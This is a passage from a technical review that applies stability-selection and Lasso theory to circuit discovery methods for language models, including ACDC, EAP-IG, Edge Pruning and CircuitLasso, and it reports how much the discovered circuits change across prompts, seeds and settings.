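Philipp, Lee and Xing (2017), in *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection*, found that the bound became less reliable as the base method became more complicated. They note that even a small change to a set of equal correlations breaks exchangeability. In their simulations with a bound of 1, the average number of false selections was 0.20 for the Lasso and 1.27 for the group Lasso, which selects variables in predefined groups. A method with overlapping groups and several responses averaged 4.95, and 12.95 on simulated human genome data. On three other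 kinds of data, the same method averaged less than 0.01. They suggest that overlapping groups tend to produce either no false selections or many at once. Circuits might have a similar problem, because many edges share each attention head.

For the plain Lasso, the bound is usually too conservative. *Integrated path stability selection* (Melikechi and Miller, 2024) simulated 200 observations of 1,000 independent variables, 20 of them true. Stability selection usually made no false selections but found few of the true variables. The cross-validated Lasso found about 14 true variables and more than 50 false ones. The paper's alternative averages a function of each variable's selection frequency over the penalties instead of taking the maximum, which allows a much tighter bound. On one simulated dataset with 15 true variables and a target of one false selection, stability selection found two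 true variables, while two versions of the alternative found six and eight.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that results vary little for cutoffs between 0.6 and 0.9, but Melikechi and Miller cite later studies in which the choice mattered even within that range.

### Complementary pairs

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed the assumptions about exchangeability and guessing. They repeatedly split the data at random into two halves, called a complementary pair, and run the base method on both. They recommend 50 pairs, although their bound holds even for one. The original proof requires running the method on every possible half-sample, which is impractical for all but tiny datasets.

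Their bound replaces false variables with rarely selected ones. Let a variable's selection probability be the chance that the base method selects it on a fresh half-sample, and call the variable rarely selected if this probability is at most θ. The expected number of rarely selected variables that pass the cutoff is at most

θ / (2π − 1)

times the expected number that the base method selects on one half-sample. For example, suppose the base method selects 50 of 1,000 variables, so that the average selection probability is 0.05. With θ = 0.05 and a cutoff of 0.6, complementary pairs keep at most a quarter as many below-average variables as a single half-sample does.

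Setting θ to q/p gives the same formula as before, q²/((2π − 1)p), but it now bounds the expected number of rarely selected edges instead of false edges. In the illustration with 161 edges, q/p is about 0.005, so the guarantee is that the final circuit contains, on average, at most one edge that the discovery method would select on fewer than about 0.5 per cent of half-samples. This holds whether or not the edges are exchangeable, and it doesn't require a definition of a false edge. The prompts must still be independent draws from one distribution.

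A related inequality applies to each variable separately. A variable with selection probability r passes the cutoff π with probability at most r²/(2π − 1). With a cutoff of 0.9, this bound is 0.11 for r = 0.3 and 0.31 for r = 0.5. When r is above about 0.89, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no protection.

Shah and Samworth also prove a bound on how many frequently selected variables the procedure misses, but it applies only to cutoffs below 0.5, so no single cutoff has both guarantees. They prove tighter versions of the main bound by assuming that the selection frequencies of rarely selected variables follow a smooth, single-peaked distribution. On measurements of 1,908 genes in colon tissue, using a tighter version raised the average number of genes selected from 1.1 to 5.1 at the same target of 0.5 rarely selected genes.

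### A false variable that the Lasso always selects

A false variable can be selected often, as the earlier three-variable example shows. In large samples, the Lasso selects the false variable, X₃, at every penalty below 1.2. The selection frequency of X₃ is therefore close to 1, and stability selection keeps it at any of the usual cutoffs.

Suppose these three variables are among 200 candidates and the Lasso selects exactly X₁, X₂ and X₃ on each half-sample. With a cutoff of 0.9, the original formula gives 3²/(0.8 × 200), or about 0.06 expected false selections, but the actual number is 1. The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes exchangeability, and the Lasso is much more likely to select X₃ than any other false variable. Shah and Samworth's bound still holds, but it covers only rarely selected variables, and X₃ is selected every time.

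Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2026) explain in *2D Stability Selection* that resampling changes the observations but not the variables. They simulated 100 observations of 1,000 variables in which ten false variables violated the irrepresentable condition. On average, the Lasso selected each of these ten in 47 per cent of half-samples and each of four weak true variables in 56 per cent. No cutoff could cleanly separate groups with such similar frequencies.

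### Random penalties

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's solution, the randomised Lasso, also gives every variable its own random penalty on each run. In the simplest version, each penalty is either λ or λ/α, for some α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5 and equal probabilities, this means flipping a coin for each variable and doubling its penalty on heads.

With unlimited data and a small λ, the Lasso always selects X₁ and X₂ but shrinks each coefficient by that variable's penalty. It also selects X₃ if X₃'s covariance with the residual exceeds X₃'s own penalty. This covariance is 0.6 times the sum of the penalties on X₁ and X₂, because X₃ has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them.

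| Penalties on X₁ and X₂ | Probability | Covariance of X₃ with the remainder | Selects X₃ if its penalty is λ? | Selects X₃ if its penalty is 2λ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both λ | 1/4 | 1.2λ | yes | no |
| one λ, one 2λ | 1/2 | 1.8λ | yes | no |
| both 2λ | 1/4 | 2.4λ | yes | yes |

Half of the time, X₃'s penalty is λ and the Lasso selects it. The other half, its penalty is 2λ and the Lasso selects it only if both true variables also have doubled penalties, which happens a quarter of the time. The selection frequency of X₃ is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.625, while X₁ and X₂ stay at 1. Cutoffs of 0.6 and 0.9 are both within the recommended range, but X₃ is kept at 0.6 and removed at 0.9.

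Multiplying the penalties by five instead of two would not help, since X₃ would enter in the same cases. Changing the coin's bias would help very little, because if each penalty is doubled with probability h, the frequency of X₃ is 1 − h + h³, which never falls below about 0.615.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that the randomised Lasso can select the right variables even when the irrepresentable condition fails. Their theorem requires that small groups of variables not be too close to collinear and that the true coefficients be large enough. Under these conditions, the method works for every cutoff sufficiently close to 1, but the theorem does not give a value to use in practice. In the vitamin data, with penalties up to five times as large, all six unshuffled genes ranked above every shuffled one.

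Some kinds of randomness don't remove X₃. *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard, 2014) runs the base method on random subsets of the variables. This generally improved selection in the paper's experiments unless the subsets were too small. But omitting X₁ or X₂ leaves more of the signal for X₃ to explain, so at small penalties the Lasso would select X₃ in every subset that contains it.

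Nouraie and colleagues add random noise to the variables, which on average has the same effect as a ridge penalty. In their simulation, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 reduced the average selection frequency of the ten false variables from 47 to 9 per cent. An elastic net without noise could also exclude such variables. But they show that when the true variables are uncorrelated, the ridge effect can restore the irrepresentable condition only if the false variable's covariance with the response is smaller than the Lasso penalty. For X₃ this covariance is 1.2, so the noise cannot restore the condition at any penalty low enough for the Lasso to select any variable.

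### Near-duplicates split the vote

Stability selection can also discard variables that matter. If two variables are nearly identical and the Lasso selects only one of them on each half-sample, each variable has a selection frequency of about 0.5. Both miss a cutoff of 0.6 or more, although the Lasso selected one of them every time.

Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved that stability selection can rank a weaker predictor above better ones. In their example, the response depends on a hidden variable and on an observed variable with a slightly weaker effect. The data also contain two equally good, slightly noisy copies of the hidden variable. If the base method selects the first two variables to enter the Lasso, then in large samples the selection frequency of each copy tends to 1/2 and that of the weaker variable tends to 1, even though either copy would predict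 the response better. With ten copies, each would be selected only about a tenth of the time.

Using half-samples makes the copy more likely to enter before the true variable. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.99, the copy would enter first in about 31 per cent of half-samples of 50 observations, up from 24 per cent in full samples of 100. The true variable's selection frequency would then average 69 per cent, well below a cutoff of 90 per cent. Two interchangeable sub-circuits in a model could both miss the cutoff in the same way if the discovery method found only one of them on each run.

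Faletto and Bien instead group similar variables into clusters first, then count a cluster as selected on a half-sample if the base method selects at least one of its members. If the method selects one copy of a variable on about half of the half-samples and the other copy on the rest, their cluster has a selection frequency of about 1. For prediction, one can average the cluster's members, giving more weight to those that the Lasso selects more often.

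Shah and Samworth's bound still applies with clusters in place of variables. Larger clusters mean fewer candidates, so the method has to select fewer of them per half-sample to keep the same bound at the same cutoff. For example, with a cutoff of 0.9 and a bound of 1, the method could select 161 of the 32,491 edges per half-sample, but only about 63 clusters if the edges were grouped into 5,000 clusters.

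The clusters have to come from prior knowledge or from a separate analysis of the correlations. The bound holds for any division of the variables, even a meaningless one, so it is no evidence that the clusters are sensible. Clustering also doesn't solve the problem with X₃. If X₃ has its own cluster, the procedure keeps it as before. If it shares a cluster with X₁ and X₂, the cluster has a frequency of 1, but we can't tell from this which of its members affect the response.

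## How do circuit discovery methods select edges, and does the statistical theory apply to them?

The Lasso selects variables using only observed data. Most circuit discovery methods test edges more directly, by patching them and measuring what changes. Some then remove edges one at a time, some score every edge and keep the highest-scoring ones, and some train a mask. One recent method skips patching and runs the Lasso on the model's activations.

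### Greedy removal: ACDC

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that automates a search researchers had been doing by hand. ACDC starts with the full model and works backwards from the output. At each component, it goes through the incoming edges one at a time, replacing each edge's value with the value from the corrupted prompt. It then measures how far the predictions have moved from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. If patching the edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the edge before testing the next one.

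The threshold plays the part of the sparsity penalty. ACDC removes an edge exactly when doing so lowers

D_KL(model ‖ circuit) + τ × (number of edges),

so it makes one greedy pass at minimising this sum. A fixed charge for each item kept, whatever its size, is known as an L0 penalty. The closest procedure in regression is backward elimination, which starts with all the variables and drops the least useful. The choice of τ matters a great deal. On a task about completing Python documentation, in a small model with 1,377 edges, ACDC kept 258 edges at τ = 0.005 and 34 at τ = 0.095.

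ACDC has no random step, but its result can depend on the order in which it tests edges, because the edges it has already removed stay removed during later tests. Conmy and colleagues normally went from higher-numbered attention heads to lower-numbered ones. On one task they got better circuits by reversing this order, although the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

### Scoring every edge: EAP and EAP-IG

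ACDC runs the model again for every edge, which is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates all the patching effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The score of an edge with value e is

(e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e,

where L is the measure of performance and the gradient comes from the clean prompt. EAP averages the scores over prompts and keeps the k edges with the largest absolute values. Here k sets the sparsity. Nothing in the recipe is random.

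The formula assumes that performance changes linearly as the edge moves from its clean to its corrupted value, but often it doesn't. On the Python task, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relationship between EAP scores and exact patching effects (R² = 0.27), and EAP overestimated the effects by a factor of about two. Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. They also select edges slightly differently, building the circuit greedily and then pruning it, so the chosen edges are not necessarily those with the highest scores.

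Each score is an average over prompts, so the ordinary statistics of averages apply. If two edges on either side of the cutoff have true average scores 0.01 apart, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts, they would swap places in about 16 per cent of samples of 100 prompts, but in fewer than 0.1 per cent of samples of 1,000. Using more prompts therefore makes the ranking reliable unless two edges are tied, but it doesn't reduce the error in the straight-line approximation.

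### Learned masks

A mask assigns each component or edge a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the model uses the clean value, at 0 it uses the corrupted value, and in between it uses a blend. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together, balancing closeness to the full model's predictions against the number of parts kept. Subnetwork probing, which Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced in 2021 and Conmy and colleagues adapted, masks whole components. It weights the sparsity term by λ and rounds the mask to 0 or 1 at the end.

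Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, mask individual edges instead. They object that ACDC and EAP judge edges without properly accounting for how edges interact, which joint training can do. Their penalty pushes the share of edges removed, s, towards a target t:

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)².

Training adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ automatically and gradually raises t from 0. Runs usually settle slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues advise setting it above 1, a value no circuit can reach. The user therefore controls the circuit's size only indirectly. Each training step draws a new random mask value for every edge from a distribution that training shifts towards 0 or 1, and a final threshold, such as 0.5, determines which edges the circuit keeps. On a version of IOI with many templates, Edge Pruning matched the faithfulness of the next-best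 method with 2.65 times fewer edges.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero (all but about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models), then learned masks over individual neurons and channels. Their gates are strictly on or off and involve no sampling, so randomness enters instead through the mask's starting values, which are Gaussian noise. The loss penalizes each node kept. After training the mask, they searched for the number of nodes that just meets a target loss on the task, normally 0.15, so the target determines the circuit's final size. For the circuits they studied closely, they also removed leftover nodes by hand and in a few cases merged nodes that seemed redundant, which two researchers could easily do differently.

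A mask's starting point matters because gradient descent may not find the best mask. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar difficulty for sparse regression in their review *High-Dimensional Statistics*. In some hard cases, the low-loss solutions form separate clusters with high-loss regions between them. A random start is typically in a cluster that doesn't contain the true solution, and gradient descent won't cross to another cluster. This result depends on the particular loss function, so for circuit masks it is only a reason to try several starting points.

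### Sparse regression: CircuitLasso

CircuitLasso comes closest to the statistical theory, because it is a Lasso. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, record the activations of N components on many prompts in a matrix X and solve

min over A of ‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁,

where A[i, j] is the weight of the connection from component i to component j. They fix A[i, j] at zero unless i comes before j in the model's order of computation. The problem then splits into separate Lasso regressions, each of which predicts later activations from earlier ones. The method needs one forward pass per prompt and no patching. The objective is also convex, so there are no poor local solutions to get stuck in and the starting point does not matter, except when several solutions tie.

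Yin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their regression's assumptions fail. Transformers are not linear. The error term represents whatever a linear formula misses, rather than random noise, because the same prompt always gives the same activations. The regression also omits some causes, such as the part of the activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. They therefore describe the regression as a surrogate and don't claim that it identifies the true causal graph.

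They claim that the Lasso largely preserves the right connections under moderate departures from linearity, and that the L1 penalty makes the result a conservative map of the strongest dependencies. Both claims are too optimistic when activations are correlated. Their discussion of assumptions leaves out the irrepresentable condition. In the earlier three-variable example, a heavy penalty kept only the false variable. Omitting a cause makes the problem worse. Without X₁ in that regression, X₃ would get a coefficient of 0.94 even with no penalty.

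InterpBench is a collection of small transformers with known circuits, so a method's errors can be counted as spurious edges plus missed edges. Over 17 InterpBench tasks (16 synthetic ones and IOI), CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 errors, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP, and ran about three times as fast as EAP-IG. A nonlinear version averaged 2.84 errors but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one.

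These error counts look low mainly because the circuits are small. The 16 synthetic circuits have 3.3 edges on average, so a method that returned no edges would average 3.3 errors. On those 16 tasks, CircuitLasso averaged 2.3 errors, EAP-IG 2.2 and EAP 3.1. CircuitLasso found only about 40 per cent of the true edges in an average task, and missed edges made up 81 per cent of its errors.

The researchers ran each task three times with different seeds and prompt samples. In 11 of the 16 synthetic tasks, no method's error count changed between runs. But the count would also stay constant if a method missed a different edge each time, so this is not direct evidence that the methods selected the same edges in every run.

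Yin and colleagues also applied CircuitLasso to SAE features in GPT-2 small, using 8,551 sentences from a collection labelled for grammaticality. CircuitLasso connected a layer-12 feature that responds to words ending in "-self" to a layer-11 feature for hunger and thirst. They call this link spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences. One of their checks supports this. Replacing "himself" with "him" in "He said that himself was hungry" reduced the "-self" feature's activation from 1.35 to 0, although "hungry" was still there. As with X₃, more sentences of the same kind would not remove the link. Patching the hunger feature in layer 11 would test the link directly.

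Their appendix varies the penalty only in the regression that predicts grammaticality from the last layer's features, and it reports accuracy but not which features each penalty selects. Test accuracy was 71.1 per cent with no penalty, 72.8 per cent at λ = 0.00001 and 72.5 per cent at λ = 0.00005. Raising λ from 0.00001 to 0.00005 reduced the total size of the coefficients by 80 per cent. Regressions with different penalties can thus predict almost equally well while weighting the features very differently. Accuracy was still 69.1 per cent with nearly all the weight gone, so it is weak evidence of which features belong in the circuit.

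### What patching changes

Correlation misleads the Lasso because it is fitted to data in which the variables move together. Changing X₃ while holding X₁ and X₂ fixed would leave Y = X₁ + X₂ unchanged, however strongly X₃ correlates with them, so exact patching would give X₃ a score of zero. Circuit researchers can run this experiment on any edge and, as Méloux and colleagues note, compute the effect exactly for a given prompt and its corrupted version. There is no measurement noise, only variation from one prompt to another.

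An L0 penalty also avoids the shrinkage that caused X₃ to be selected. Suppose we choose the set of variables that minimises the unexplained variance plus λ per variable. The true pair explains all the variance, so its total is 2λ. X₃ alone leaves 0.56 unexplained, so its total is 0.56 + λ. The true pair is therefore the best choice at every λ below 0.56. Mask methods with an L0 penalty have the same advantage in principle, if training finds the best mask.

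### Redundant and backup components

Patching has a different weakness because the effect of changing one variable in a transformer often depends on the others, unlike in a linear model. Redundancy is the clearest case.

Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer in which two attention heads feed an OR gate. Its output is

1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂),

which is 1 if either input is 1. When both inputs are on, removing one changes nothing, and removing both reduces the output to 0. Single-edge patching gives each input a score of 0, although together they account for everything. ACDC removes the first input it tests, since nothing changes, and then has to keep the second. In their experiment, ACDC and subnetwork probing each found one of the two inputs, and a gradient-based method for scoring components found neither.

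EAP would also miss both, because the gradient is zero when both inputs are on. EAP-IG helps here by averaging gradients along a path. If both inputs fall from 1 to 0 together, the gradient is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, so each input would get a score of 0.5.

When two inputs are duplicates, an L1 penalty on their masks doesn't determine a unique solution, just as the Lasso doesn't with duplicate variables. Any mask values z₁ and z₂ that add up to 1 give a perfect output with the same penalty. Values of 0.7 and 0.3 are as good as 0.3 and 0.7, but rounding them gives different circuits. With an L0 penalty, keeping only the first input is exactly as good as keeping only the second. In both cases, the random initialization or the sampled gates may determine which input is kept.

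The backup heads in the IOI circuit are less symmetrical. They get low scores when a method patches one edge at a time in the intact model, because the name movers are still doing the copying. ACDC may still find them, but only if it has already removed enough of the name movers' edges. Unlike a near-copy in a regression, a backup head need not correlate with the head it replaces, so a search for correlated activations could easily overlook it.

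### Is there a true sparse circuit?

The theorems about the Lasso assume that most of the true coefficients are exactly zero. Transformers that researchers compile from short programs satisfy this assumption. ACDC (when it patches in zeros) and Edge Pruning both perfectly recovered the known circuits in two such models.

It is much less clear for models that learn from text. Gao and colleagues found that they could make their circuits as accurate as they liked by adding more edges. If edge effects shrink gradually, with no gap between important and unimportant edges, the choice of τ or k determines where the circuit ends. Such a model would also violate the Lasso theory's assumption that true coefficients exceed a minimum size. Strong edges should then reappear in every run, while those near the cutoff keep changing.

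The assumption is more plausible for weight-sparse transformers. Gao and colleagues' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with a similar prediction loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to match the ability of dense ones, and Gao and colleagues concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

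A selection method will return something even when there is no circuit to find. Conmy and colleagues shuffled parts of a model's weights, which left it unable to do the task, and searched for a circuit again. Subnetwork probing could still partly reproduce the original model's behaviour, especially when it patched in zeros. They took this as a sign that subnetwork probing is somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

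### Which results carry over?

| Result | CircuitLasso | Methods that patch or mask edges |
|---|---|---|
| Irrepresentable condition | Applies to recovery of the best linear fit, if that fit is sparse | Does not apply |
| Ties between exact duplicates | Apply exactly | Apply exactly to a symmetrical OR gate, otherwise a guide |
| Wainwright's sample-size threshold | Rough guide | Does not apply |
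| Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound on false selections | Assumptions doubtful | Assumptions doubtful |
| Shah and Samworth's bound on rarely selected edges | Applies | Applies |

For CircuitLasso, the irrepresentable condition determines whether the Lasso will select the variables in the best linear fit when given a large sample of prompts. Those variables need not be causes, as the hunger feature shows. Wainwright's formula suggests that the number of prompts was probably not the main obstacle in that experiment. With 32,768 candidate features and 8,551 sentences, the Lasso could recover up to about 390 true inputs per feature if the features were uncorrelated and Gaussian, though SAE features are neither.

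Shah and Samworth's bound applies to every method, provided the prompts are drawn independently, because it does not depend on how a method selects edges. For mask learning, each run can also use a new random seed, and the selection probability is then an average over both seeds and prompts.

The bound covers only what varies between runs. In the OR-gate example, ACDC always tests the two inputs in the same order, so one would have a selection frequency of 1 and the other 0, however many times the prompts were resampled. Randomising the order on each run would bring both frequencies to about 0.5, which would reveal the redundancy but leave both edges below the usual cutoffs.

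## How much do circuits change with new prompts, seeds and settings?

Most of the evidence comes from EAP and its variants, because they are fast enough to run hundreds of times. Méloux and colleagues applied EAP-IG to GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Their tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement.

### Variation between prompts

Circuits depend on average edge scores, so the researchers first measured how much an edge's score varies across prompts. They computed exact patching effects in GPT-2 small for IOI and Greater-Than. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. EAP's estimates varied more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean.

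Averaging over many prompts reduces this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, 100 prompts give a standard error of 10 per cent of the mean. Even so, the circuits changed a good deal when Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on 100 bootstrap samples of the original dataset, on freshly generated datasets for the same tasks, and on paraphrased prompts for IOI and Greater-Than. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

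| Task | Model | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
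| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Overall mean | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The overall bootstrap mean includes a perfect score for GPT-2 small's subject–verb agreement circuit. That score is not very informative because the circuit had only one edge, and without it the mean falls to 0.50. The overall paraphrase mean covers fewer cases than the others. Across the five combinations of task and model that have all three scores, the means are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for fresh datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

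Some pairs of circuits overlapped much more than others. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the bootstrap overlap scores had a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.33.

The bootstrap gives the lowest agreement, which is surprising because all of its datasets reuse the same prompts. One possible reason is repetition. A bootstrap dataset contains only about 63 per cent of the original prompts, and about 8 per cent of the original prompts appear three or more times, so a few unusual prompts can have a large influence. Méloux and colleagues take the low score as a sign that average edge scores depend heavily on which prompts are in the dataset.

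But repetition is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Each bootstrap average is noisier than the average of a fresh dataset of the same size, but bootstrap averages also share the original dataset's errors. These effects cancel out, so two bootstrap averages should differ about as much as the averages of two fresh datasets. The original dataset may therefore have been smaller than the fresh ones, or its prompts may have been different. The Llama circuits' errors on IOI also suggest this. The circuits' predictions differed from the full model's on 66 to 69 per cent of prompts under the bootstrap, compared with 15 to 22 per cent for fresh datasets, and resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a large difference.

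Méloux and colleagues also conclude that circuits are less stable in larger models, though their evidence is mixed. On IOI, GPT-2 small scored far higher than Llama-3.2-1B under the bootstrap (0.67 against 0.39), but only slightly higher on fresh datasets (0.88 against 0.86).

Other researchers have found more stable circuits with the same method. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, repeated an EAP-IG search with three seeds and different subsets of prompts. The Jaccard index between the circuits was 0.8 to 1.0 at every circuit size. EAP-IG has no random step of its own, so the remaining differences probably came from the prompts.

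### How a cutoff amplifies small changes

When a method selects edges by their scores, small changes in the scores can cause large changes in the circuit. Suppose a method scores eight edges on two samples of prompts and keeps the top four each time.

| Edge | Score in sample A | Score in sample B | Kept in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | both |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | both |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.50 | A only |
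| 4 | 0.51 | 0.49 | A only |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | B only |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.51 | B only |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.30 | neither |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.10 | neither |

No score changes by more than 0.02, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.998. But the circuits share only two of the six edges that appear in either, so their Jaccard index is 0.33.

The damage depends on how many edges have scores near the cutoff. Suppose the errors in the two samples are independent and normally distributed with standard error s, and there are d edges per unit of score around the cutoff. The expected number of edges that are in the first circuit but not the second is then about

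d · s / √π ≈ 0.56 · d · s.

For example, a circuit might have 200 edges, a cutoff of 0.010 and a standard error of 0.001. An edge at the cutoff would have this standard error with 100 prompts if its standard deviation equalled its mean. If each interval of 0.001 around the cutoff contains 20 edges, about 11 of the 200 edges change, and the Jaccard index is 0.89. If each interval contains 100 edges, about 56 change, and the index falls to 0.56. Using four times as many prompts would halve the standard error and raise the index to 0.75 in the second case.

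*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) avoids the problem by keeping the score of every edge instead of using a cutoff, and calls the result a "soft circuit". It measures how similarly two soft circuits rank the edges using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0.81 in the example with eight edges. However, in a real model, the order of thousands of negligible edges counts as much as the order of the important ones.

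### A better estimate of edge scores

Some of the noise in the scores comes from EAP-IG's approximation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) proposes a replacement, conductance-based EAP (CEAP).

EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's value by the average gradient, as if the value changed by the same amount at each step from the corrupted to the clean input. CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the edge's value during that step, then adds up the results.

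In an example adapted from one in the paper, EAP-IG ranks an edge with a smaller effect above one with a larger effect. The input moves in three equal steps. The first edge's value rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, and the output's slope with respect to it is 1, 0 and 1, so the edge changes the output by 2/3 in total. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average slope of 2/3 and gives the edge a score of 1.11. The second edge's value rises by 1 in each step with a constant slope of 1/3, so it changes the output by 1, and EAP-IG gives it a score of 1. CEAP gives the correct scores of 2/3 and 1.

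Wu and colleagues proved that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate contributions. Edges in a transformer interact in more complicated ways, so the proof doesn't guarantee a correct ranking there.

They also tested both methods on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models, using the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. From about 10,000 prompts per task, they drew four samples of 1,000, found a circuit from each, and compared all six pairs of circuits, treating each template separately. CEAP's Jaccard index was higher than EAP-IG's or about the same. The paper plots these results without giving an overall average, so there is no single figure for how much instability CEAP removes. CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful. Both methods used 200 steps, whereas Hanna and colleagues recommend five for EAP-IG, so CEAP's advantage might be different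 with fewer steps.

### Prompts with different wording

Wu and colleagues argue that circuits change with wording because the model actually processes different templates differently. They compared circuits found separately for each of 1,000 prompts. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also depended on the template for IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M.

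The circuits for the prompts "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent" had 712 and 754 edges. Their Jaccard index was 0.13, which corresponds to about 164 shared edges.

Differences between the experiments may explain why this seems to conflict with the mean of 0.80 for paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues averaged the scores over a whole dataset before selecting edges, and they didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts. Averaging can make a circuit look more stable than the circuits for individual prompts. If the model uses one set of edges for half of the prompts and another set for the rest, the strongest edges from both sets could appear in every rerun, even though the model doesn't use them all for any single prompt.

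Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. Their subject-verb agreement prompts only weakly support this broad claim, since some differ in more than wording. After "The senators like to watch television shows and", the next verb should agree with the first noun, while after "The teachers the parent" it should agree with the second. A model could reasonably use different circuits for these prompts, which might well count as different tasks.

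They also tested whether the weight-sparse transformers from OpenAI use the same circuit for every template. One task was to close a string in code with the right kind of quotation mark. As the number of nonzero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, the mean Jaccard index between circuits for different templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34. It was about 0.37 in ordinary dense models. On a second coding task, the index rose from 0.36 to 0.45, compared with 0.39 to 0.42 in dense models. Circuits for different tasks also became more alike as the models became sparser, so the increase may only mean that the remaining connections serve more purposes.

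Sun found that circuits in Gemma-2-2B differed between kinds of addition problem. He divided the problems into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight, and compared their soft circuits. With a correlation threshold of 0.6, the subtasks formed about five groups. Problems with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number. In some cases, swapping the two lengths also changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. But the number of groups depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4 there was only one group, and as the threshold approached 1, every subtask became its own group.

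### Faithfulness on single prompts

A circuit that is faithful on average can be very unfaithful on a particular prompt. Wu and colleagues measured unfaithfulness as the distance between a circuit's normalised faithfulness and 1. They found an unfaithfulness of about 20 on one agreement prompt, even though they had built the circuit for that prompt alone.

The main cause is division by a very small number. Suppose switching from the corrupted to the clean input changes the full model's output by 0.50 and the circuit's by 0.54. The gap is 0.04, so the unfaithfulness is 0.04/0.50, or 0.08. If the changes are instead 0.01 and 0.05, the gap is the same but the unfaithfulness is 0.04/0.01, or 4. When the model's response to a prompt is weak, many minor edges also account for a larger share of that response, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out more of it.

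Wu and colleagues therefore regard this kind of variation as largely harmless. They recommend summing the changes over all prompts before dividing, so that prompts with weak responses do not dominate the result.

### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied the method. The next table shows their results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each cell gives a circuit's Jaccard index with the median circuit for that task, then the number of edges in the circuit. The median circuit is one of the seven, so its index is 1. "EAP-IG (activations)" gradually changes the activations inside the model instead of the input, and "Two-point" averages the gradients at only the clean and corrupted inputs.

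| Estimate | Scores combined by | Patched-in value | Greater-Than | IOI | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | sum | corrupted | 0.417 (23) | 0.286 (3) | 0.536 (18) |
| EAP-IG (activations) | sum | corrupted | 0.098 (17) | 0.125 (12) | 0.531 (24) |
| EAP-IG | median | corrupted | 0.086 (10) | 1.000 (6) | 0.840 (21) |
| EAP-IG | sum | average | 1.000 (28) | 0.182 (7) | 0.960 (24) |
| EAP-IG | sum | average by position | 0.298 (33) | 1.000 (6) | 0.808 (22) |
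| EAP-IG | sum | corrupted | 0.571 (16) | 0.182 (7) | 1.000 (25) |
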